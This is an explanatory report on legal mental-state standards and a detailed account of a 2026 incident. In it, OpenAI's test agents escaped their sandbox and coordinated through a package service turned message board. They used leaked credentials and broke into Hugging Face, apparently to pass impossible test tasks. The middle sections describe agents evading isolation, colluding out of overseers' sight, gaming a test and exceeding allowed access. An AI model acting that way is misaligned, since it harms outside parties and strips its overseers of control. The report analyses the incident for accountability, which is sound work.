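# Negligence or Deliberate Conduct in AI Incidents: Telling Them Apart, and Proving Intent When the Logs Are Not Public

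## What separates negligence, recklessness, knowledge and intent?

When an AI system causes harm, what happens to the people behind it depends heavily on what they knew, foresaw or wanted when they acted. Lawyers call this mental state mens rea, and American law generally uses four grades of it: negligence, recklessness, knowledge and intent. Telling them apart has become harder since companies began to run AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often many in a row without human approval. The person whose mental state matters may be asleep when the agent does the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and subpoenas and lawsuits followed. Much of the evidence in such disputes is in logs, the stored records of what a system or its operators did, which companies rarely publish.

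In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper rents space on a server and tells an AI agent to clear out old files. The agent deletes a folder belonging to a stranger who rents space on the same machine. The shopkeeper was negligent if she never wondered whether anyone else used the server, although the rental terms mentioned it. She was reckless if she had read the terms and thought the agent might well delete someone else's files, but started it anyway because checking would have taken her the afternoon. She acted with knowledge if the agent showed her a plan that listed the stranger's folder and she approved it because she didn't want to start over, though she had nothing against the stranger. She acted with intent if the stranger was a business rival and she wanted the folder gone. The stranger loses the same data in all four versions, and the server's record of the deletion may well look the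 same too.

The usual American definitions come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted as a template for criminal statutes. Under the Code, a person is negligent about a result if she should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it but isn't. She is reckless if she is aware of that risk and consciously disregards it. She acts knowingly if she is aware that the result is practically certain to follow. She acts purposely, which under the Code means the same as intentionally, if causing the result is her conscious object.

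The shopkeeper moves from negligence to recklessness when she notices the risk, even if it is no larger than before. She moves from recklessness to knowledge when the harm looks likely enough to her, and only intent depends on what she wants. Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the difference between knowledge and intent with two drivers in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case about sentencing. One drives straight at a neighbour he hates. The other is fleeing a crime, sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going, though he would have preferred the road clear. The first acts with purpose and the second with knowledge, and for many legal rules the difference doesn't matter.

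The Code applies these tests separately to each element of an offence: the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. The shopkeeper always intends to run a deletion, but that does not settle whether she intends, knows or merely ought to suspect that it will destroy somebody else's data. Much confusion about AI incidents comes from failing to separate her state of mind about the act from her state of mind about its consequences.

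### How much care is reasonable?

Negligence under the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, while an ordinary civil claim for damages requires only a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, nearby tugs could have kept it afloat. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

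Suppose asking the hosting company who else uses the server would have cost the shopkeeper $50 of her time and removed a 2% chance of destroying $10,000 worth of someone's data. P × L is then 0.02 × $10,000, or $200. Asking would have cost less than that, so failing to ask was negligent. If only a $500 audit could have revealed the other tenant, skipping the audit would not have been negligent.

Hand stressed that the values in his formula vary with time and place, since a barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour. By the same reasoning, an operator owes more care when an agent can delete files than when it can only read them. P, the probability of harm, is usually the hardest value to estimate, because before a first accident there may be little evidence except the developer's own tests. The formula also leaves out state of mind. The shopkeeper who never thought of the other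 tenants fails it, and so does the one who thought of them and ignored the risk. Failing the test therefore shows that someone was careless, but doesn't rule out recklessness, knowledge or intent.

### Wilful blindness and gross negligence

Wilful blindness and deliberate indifference do not fit neatly into the four grades. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true, and courts often treat it as knowledge. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy, and he missed SEB's patent. The Supreme Court held that SEB had to prove knowledge, and that a lower court was wrong to accept "deliberate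 indifference" to a known risk instead. SEB still won, because the justices thought the evidence showed wilful blindness.

Under Justice Samuel Alito's opinion, the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. If the shopkeeper suspects that she shares the server and doesn't look, she is at most reckless. If she is nearly sure of it and tells the agent to leave the owners' names out of its plan so that she won't see them, a court could treat her as knowing. Knowledge of a fact is easier to prove under the *Model Penal Code*, where awareness of a high probability is enough, even without active avoidance, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* noted that the Supreme Court had never before accepted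 wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

The doctrine of wilful blindness has limited use in AI cases because it covers only facts that already exist, such as the presence of another tenant on the server. The belief that an agent will probably get out of its test environment some day concerns a future result, and for results the Code still requires practical certainty. A company that avoids testing its agent may therefore be seriously reckless without being wilfully blind to anything.

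Gross negligence is harder to distinguish from recklessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines it as taking no care at all, or falling extremely far short of what a reasonably careful person would have done. According to its notes, most courts place gross negligence short of recklessness and think it differs from ordinary negligence only in degree. On that view, a person can be grossly negligent without noticing the danger. But California's instruction on criminal negligence, *CALCRIM No. 253* (2025), defines that term partly as acting "in a reckless way".

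The definition of recklessness also varies. California's jury instruction for elder-abuse cases, *CACI No. 3113* (2025), requires that the defendant knew harm was highly probable, while the Code requires only awareness of a substantial risk. A developer who saw a 10% chance of serious damage and went ahead for no good reason could be reckless under the Code but not under the elder-abuse instruction. Whether an AI company was reckless, as a complaint or news story may claim, can therefore depend on the definition used.

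### Whose mental state?

The shopkeeper's case is simpler than most because she both gave the instruction and ran the agent. Usually a user gives the instruction, a developer has built the system, and a separate deployer may have put it to use. The law judges each of them separately. A user might want a rival's data deleted even though the developer took every sensible precaution. Another user might innocently ask for a tidy-up and lose important data because the developer shipped an agent that never asks for confirmation before deleting.

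The AI system is a third candidate, though courts can't currently convict one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that current law treats an AI system as software or property, without legal personhood or the capacity for a guilty mind. Whether such a system can intend anything in some other sense is a separate question. Krook sees a "responsibility gap" because the agent can't be guilty and neither the developer nor the user could predict what it would do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is much less worried and argues that the general rules on civil wrongs, contracts and crime are as ready for AI as they were for earlier technologies.

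Whether Dickinson or Krook is right seems to depend on the grade of fault. Dickinson's confidence looks reasonable for negligence. A company can be negligent without being able to predict the exact accident, as long as the risk was foreseeable and a worthwhile precaution was missing. An agent's unpredictability is therefore no defence if the company knew, or should have known, about it. Krook's gap is real for crimes that require knowledge or intent, because there may be no human who knew what the agent was about to do.

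A company can have knowledge or intent only through its people, but an engineer's awareness of a risk does not automatically count as the company's. For some purposes, the engineer's rank decides whether it does.

### A deliberate decision is not an intended harm

Many arguments about AI incidents depend on a setting that someone changed. For example, an engineer switches off a safeguard, the agent then does damage, and the log shows that the engineer switched it off deliberately. The company acted intentionally in disabling the safeguard, but that alone does not establish that it intended the damage.

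In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (Ginsburg, 1998), the Supreme Court held that an injury is "willful" under bankruptcy law only if the person intended the injury itself, not just the act that caused it. Dr Paul Geiger gave a patient with an infected foot oral penicillin, although he knew that intravenous penicillin would have worked better, because he understood that she wanted to keep costs down. He later cancelled her transfer to a specialist and stopped the antibiotics, believing that the infection had subsided. She lost her leg below the knee, and a jury awarded her and her husband about $355,000. Geiger went bankrupt. Bankruptcy wipes out most debts but not those for "willful and malicious injury", and the couple argued that the award qualified because his treatment choices had been deliberate. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg rejected this argument because it would also make a driver who deliberately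 turns left without checking for oncoming traffic guilty of wilful injury if someone were hurt.

An engineer's decision to switch off a safeguard can be strong evidence of her state of mind. It suggests recklessness if she knew what the safeguard was there to prevent, and knowledge if she knew that damage was practically certain without it. Both depend on what she believed would follow, which the log entry for the switch doesn't record.

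### What the label changes

The grade of fault most obviously affects criminal liability. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness, so negligence alone is not a crime unless the legislature has made it one. Proof of a higher grade also satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who proves that the shopkeeper wanted the data gone has met the requirement for any offence that calls for recklessness.

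In civil cases, the label decides whether a plaintiff can get punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Under California's Civil Code section 3294, a plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes both intent to injure and despicable conduct with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". A company can therefore owe punitive damages for harm that nobody intended. Many companies are protected, however, because an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or ratified the wrong, or have knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others' safety. If a junior engineer ignored a warning and no one senior ever heard of it, the company may owe only compensation.

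Insurance can have the opposite effect. Section 533 of the California Insurance Code frees an insurer from paying for a loss that the insured caused by a wilful act, but not for one caused by negligence. The law firm Blank Rome notes that reckless or grossly negligent conduct is generally insurable. A policy's own wording can narrow coverage further. In February 2026 Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence against lawsuits over social media addiction. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that he found even the negligence claims described "deliberate acts rather than accidents", and the policies covered accidents.

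A jury then found Meta negligent in one of those lawsuits, and Meta argued that the verdict showed its conduct could have been accidental. Rennie rejected that argument in the Delaware Superior Court's order of May 2026, writing that under California law a party can be liable for negligence without triggering accident cover. He was ruling on what the plaintiffs alleged, not on what Meta had intended, and he cleared the way for an appeal. The complaints' description of deliberate conduct was enough to rule out accident cover, whereas the bankruptcy question in Geiger's case was whether the doctor intended the injury. An AI company that chose its settings on purpose could therefore be found only negligent and still be uninsured.

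Fines can also depend on the label. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) found BP's conduct reckless and attributed the spill to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. PBS reported that the finding raised the penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. The court later counted 3.19 million barrels towards the penalty, according to the energy magazine E&P. The finding therefore exposed BP to about $13.7 billion in penalties, compared with about $3.5 billion for ordinary negligence.

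### How sure must a court be?

The standard of proof rises with the consequences. For ordinary civil liability, the plaintiff must show that her case is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, a preponderance of the evidence. Only this standard has a clear numerical threshold, a probability above 50%. Punitive damages in California require the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A jury could therefore find that the shopkeeper probably ignored a known risk and award the stranger compensation, but decline to award punitive damages, without contradicting itself.

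It helps to have a way of saying how far a given piece of evidence moves the question. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiply the odds before seeing the evidence by the ratio, and the result is the new odds. Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the shopkeeper was reckless rather than negligent. Then a message turns up in which she asked a friend, the day before, whether other people kept files on that server. If 60% of reckless operators would have sent such a message, and 10% of negligent ones, the ratio is 6:

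1/4 × 6 = 6/4, which is odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%.

That is enough on the balance of probabilities but far from enough for a criminal conviction. The percentages are invented, and people would dispute them in a real case, but the rule explains why some evidence that looks impressive barely changes the odds. The server's record of the deletion is about equally probable whether she overlooked the risk or ignored it, so its ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay about the same. A second message with a ratio of 6 would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, but only if it contained new information, which a forwarded copy of the first message would not.

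## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Nearly everything known about what happened at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The fullest account is its technical report of 26 August, which ends with a list of events timed to the minute. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from traces on systems it could examine. Three outside researchers read a large sample of the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general has made allegations that no court has yet tested. Times are in UTC, as in OpenAI's list.

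### A test with reduced safeguards

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. The agents also lacked those products' standard instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could fetch software only through an internal package service.

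Two models took part. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month. The outside researchers were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

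Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI had also given some agents a far larger reasoning budget than customers get, so an agent stuck on an impossible task could keep looking for another way to pass.

After the incident, OpenAI designed a test to measure how much the missing safeguards might have mattered. In that test, running the agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. No one outside OpenAI has checked that figure. It supports the company's assurance about its public products, but it also suggests how much risk the company added by testing without those safeguards.

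### The signs from May to early July

The trouble began in training, weeks before the July test. According to OpenAI's report, on 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents on the package service. Other agents found it and added their own notes, so the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access".

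Also on 26 May, agents that did have controlled web access for unrelated research found login credentials that six Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but its agents had used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they got into the company's internal systems.

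On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI writes that its responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on 4 July.

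OpenAI responded more strongly to the crash. On 5 July, its staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the routes they knew about. A rebuilt service was running early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

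According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, despite new safeguards. The earliest agents in the sample that Wijk and colleagues studied had started at around 21:00 the previous evening, so the safeguards may have lasted about three hours after testing restarted.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That appears to conflict with its account of 27 June, when responders identified the board. Both statements can be true if the responders' finding never reached the leaders. Only internal messages and incident tickets could confirm that.

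Most of the dates in OpenAI's report are when events happened, as investigators later worked out, and don't show when anyone at the company learned of them. According to the report, people were aware of the agents' misbehaviour at three points before the intrusion, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. How much those dates count against OpenAI depends on who knew what and what they expected to happen next.

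### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI reports that the agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents were using the main board within a few hours of its first message. On 9 July, agents took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left exposed to the internet. They used it as a base for their later actions. Modal and Hugging Face both say that Modal's own platform was not breached.

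Even the companies' minute-by-minute records differ in places. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's list puts the first confirmed access of that kind, in the Modal customer's application, at 11:34, more than seven hours later. The companies may have used different logs or definitions.

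On 10 July an agent found credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI counts 14 sets, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. Neither number changes the account of the break-in much, but both came from OpenAI's records, which suggests that those records are hard to interpret.

The agents first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face production system at 04:38 on 11 July, and ran their first command on one of its servers at 16:07. OpenAI says they went from controlling part of a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken some private data and many more credentials.

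At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing an approaching limit. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Why the numbers differ

News stories and court papers give different lengths for the attack because they count from different events. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on 27 July, covers actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the passages skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is just under four and a half days, the figure in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. For the first two days, the agents worked on outside systems and looked for a way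 in. The last recovered action came about two days and ten hours after the first disclosure of internal data on 11 July, which Hugging Face rounds to two and a half days "inside our infrastructure".

The third interval, at OpenAI, lasted nearly twelve days, from early on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, to the evening of 19 July, when responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. This interval is more relevant to OpenAI's supervision of its agents than the two and a half days, which matter most for judging Hugging Face's defences.

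The counts of actions and agents also measure different things. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker. The company reconstructed them partly from logs on a sandbox outside both companies, so the number is a minimum. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

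The attack looked to Hugging Face like the work of one attacker, which it called "an autonomous AI agent". Wijk and colleagues had OpenAI's records and could see that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Dividing the 17,600 actions among the 700 gives a meaningless average of about 25 each, because Hugging Face could recover only part of what the agents did, and many of their records run to millions of words or word fragments.

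The researchers' counts are estimates. They believe they saw a little over 90% of the relevant activity, and there was so much of it that they had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It described an intrusion run "end to end" by AI agents and said that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Although the company could see 17,000 of the attacker's actions, it did not yet know whose model was responsible. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions.

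OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. The later written report is probably the better source for the date.

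At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package service. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 they were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's cloud storage. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In a separate run that day, a model from the same family as OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also described this.

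The connection to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its systems were broken into. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

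In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Reuters reporting cited by Forlini. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*.

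The detailed dates support parts of both versions. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert on 19 July, and the company had started shutting down the test before it exchanged evidence with Hugging Face. But the alert was about the agents' attack on OpenAI. Their attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier and had been public for three days, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to connect the two attacks. The July announcement gave no dates for these events, so readers could easily have thought that OpenAI had detected the Hugging Face break-in on its own.

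### From seven bullet points to two reports

OpenAI's early disclosures gave little detail. Its 28 July update, published a day after Hugging Face's detailed timeline, had seven bullet points. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called for "radical transparency" on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

More details came on 26 August, when OpenAI published 37 pages and the outside researchers published 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also wrote that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

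The two reports agree on the main events, but both rest on records that OpenAI held and supplied, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to verify it. The terms of their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the training runs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Hugging Face's records offer a more independent check, but only on what happened outside OpenAI's network.

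### "Over 80" losses of control

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that other incidents included unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information.

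If the figure is right, the break-in at Hugging Face was an extreme case of something that had happened many times. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The quoted reply doesn't mention the figure.

The number is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI counts incidents. A loss of control might mean that an agent broke into another company, or only that it reached a website it should not have. Hundreds of agents sharing one message board might count as one incident or as hundreds. The interpretation also depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and when it discovered each case. If staff knew about 80 incidents before July, that would look much worse than if they found 80 while searching old records in August.

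OpenAI's statement of 28 July made the problem seem milder. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, it mentioned four accounts on four outside services that agents had used in the same incident, and "a few accounts" from other tests. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe. The statement does not necessarily contradict the later figure, because the review was unfinished and some losses of control may never have reached an outside account. California complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and has handed over mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

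### Accident, carelessness or crime?

OpenAI describes the break-in as unintended. Its July announcement called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and the technical report attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed". Willison, an independent software developer, called it an "accidental attack".

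No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and ExploitGym's instructions were to use only a specified flaw in the target program. In that sense, the attack was clearly an accident from OpenAI's point of view. "Unprecedented" is also a fair description of its scale. But the agents had been getting around their isolation since May, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of this, so the company may have been surprised only by how far they got.

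California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A group of state attorneys general had made a similar argument in August in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). One of the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its environment was secure and isolated, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

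Two decisions best support this view. On 27 June, staff let a run continue after an alert, and on 7 July, the company restarted its tests two days after finding that something had taken over the package service. In OpenAI's favour, it acted on 5 July and closed the route it had found. The agents got out again through a different weakness that nobody had known about. The hardest question for OpenAI's defence is probably whether the company should have expected another unknown weakness after seeing the same kind of agent find one.

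California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. Missing them would suggest negligence, while ignoring them would suggest recklessness. The state can plead both for now because it hasn't seen the records that would show which happened.

The harshest description is that OpenAI committed a crime. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and hacker, said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release instead of a marketing team. Schneier, a security expert, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges. The comparison is partly fair, because a person who did to Hugging Face what the agents did could expect a criminal investigation. But Hutchins also pointed out, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the legal question is whether someone hacked a website knowingly, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. California's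 lawsuit is civil and relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

OpenAI and California could both be partly right, since an event can be the first of its kind and still be one that a careful company would have guarded against. Proving the criminal accusation would also require showing what particular people knew before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| | Agreed | Disputed | What only OpenAI's records could show |
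|---|---|---|---|
| The test | OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and relied on isolation | Whether the isolation was good enough for these models | Which risks staff discussed beforehand |
| Early signs | OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July | Whether staff missed the signs or ignored them | Who saw each sign and whom they told |
| The intrusion | Agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | Whether it was a pure accident, foreseeable or a crime | What stopped so many agents at once on 12 July |
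| Discovery | Hugging Face went public on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | How much OpenAI found out by itself | Whether anyone at OpenAI suspected its agents before 19 July |
| Other incidents | OpenAI's agents also used outside accounts in other tests | How serious those incidents were | What the "over 80" losses of control were, and when staff learned of each |

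## What state of mind does the law require when an AI agent did the act?

Legislators wrote the main hacking laws with human intruders in mind, and most of those laws require that a person intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer. In July 2026 the intruders were AI agents, and the people running the test apparently believed the agents were still in their sandbox. That belief makes the hacking laws hard to use against OpenAI, even though the break-in would clearly be hacking if a person had done it. Claims of unfair competition, public nuisance or negligence require much less proof of what anyone at the company was thinking.

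### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Section 1030(a)(5) sets out three offences for causing damage. The first requires a person to knowingly send code or a command and to intend the damage it causes. The other two require intentional access without authorisation. Under the second, section 1030(a)(5)(B), the person must also have "recklessly" caused damage, while the third requires no particular state of mind about the damage. Victims can also sue under section 1030(g).

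The information offence in section 1030(a)(2) fits the events at Hugging Face best, because the agents downloaded private code. The damage offence in section 1030(a)(5)(B) is a less certain fit, because the Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file leaves the original intact. A prosecutor could answer that the agents also ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. For either offence, she would still need to find a human who intended the access.

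Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about such a case. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they think a prosecutor or a victim could plausibly call OpenAI reckless under section 1030(a)(5)(B), because the company ran a highly capable model whose task was to exploit software, deliberately disabled its safeguards, and left it a restricted connection to the outside world. That is a good argument that OpenAI was reckless about the damage, but the offence also requires intentional access, which a prosecutor could not establish just by proving that OpenAI recklessly let its agents out.

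The Act's history makes this gap hard to dispute. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions rather than "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones". OpenAI's account of what happened in July fits that exclusion well, and so does the account Anthropic gave a few days after OpenAI's announcement. As Cohen and colleagues describe Anthropic's account, its models got into the systems of three organisations because a "misconfiguration" had left some of its test environments connected to the internet.

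The British law firm Mishcon de Reya takes the view that would help OpenAI most. Its *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that the CFAA would probably prohibit the same conduct by a human, but stresses that no individual operator directed the intrusion. On this view, OpenAI wanted the agents to get a high test score, but the agents themselves chose to break into Hugging Face to get it. OpenAI can therefore say that it never intended the break-in.

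Civil claims under the Act face the same difficulty, because a victim can sue only over a violation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might rely on "theories of recklessness or foreseeability". Foreseeability alone seems unlikely to work, because section 1030(g) expressly rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a foreseeability claim against an AI developer would be close to that.

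Political pressure to prosecute has grown. On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the US Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order may make prosecutions more likely, but it can't change what a prosecutor has to prove. Its wording best fits a person who deliberately uses AI to break into a computer, which is a much easier case to prove.

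### The worm and the Porsche

Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases in which software did more than its makers intended. The older one is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet in November 1988. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and tried to make the worm spread unnoticed. He underestimated how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

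Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction. It held that "intentionally," in the version of the CFAA then in force, applied to the access and not to the damage.

The case helps a prosecutor by showing that someone can be guilty of hacking through a program he no longer controls, since Morris gave the worm no further directions after releasing it. But he had designed it to enter computers on which he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, so he intended the access even though he misjudged the damage. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox and misjudged whether they would stay there. Their mistake concerns whether they intended unauthorized access, the element on which Morris had no defence.

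*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limitation. A customer claimed in a Georgia federal court that a remote software update from Porsche had damaged the customer's car. According to Cohen and colleagues, the court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent, although Porsche had not meant to cause damage. A ruling at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it is weaker authority than a verdict. More importantly, Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

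Neither case therefore closes the gap. Records might close it if they showed that someone at OpenAI realised the agents were entering outsiders' computers and let them continue. That person could no longer call the access accidental, but her lawyers could still argue that she only tolerated it, which would be knowledge rather than intent. A court would then have to decide whether "intentionally" in the CFAA covers knowingly tolerating the access.

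### California's hacking law

The mental requirement in section 502 of California's Penal Code is easier to meet, because it is knowledge instead of intent. Among other things, the section prohibits knowingly and without permission accessing a computer or causing someone else to access it. The Penal Code defines "knowingly" as awareness of the relevant facts, so the person doesn't have to know that she is breaking the law or want the access to happen.

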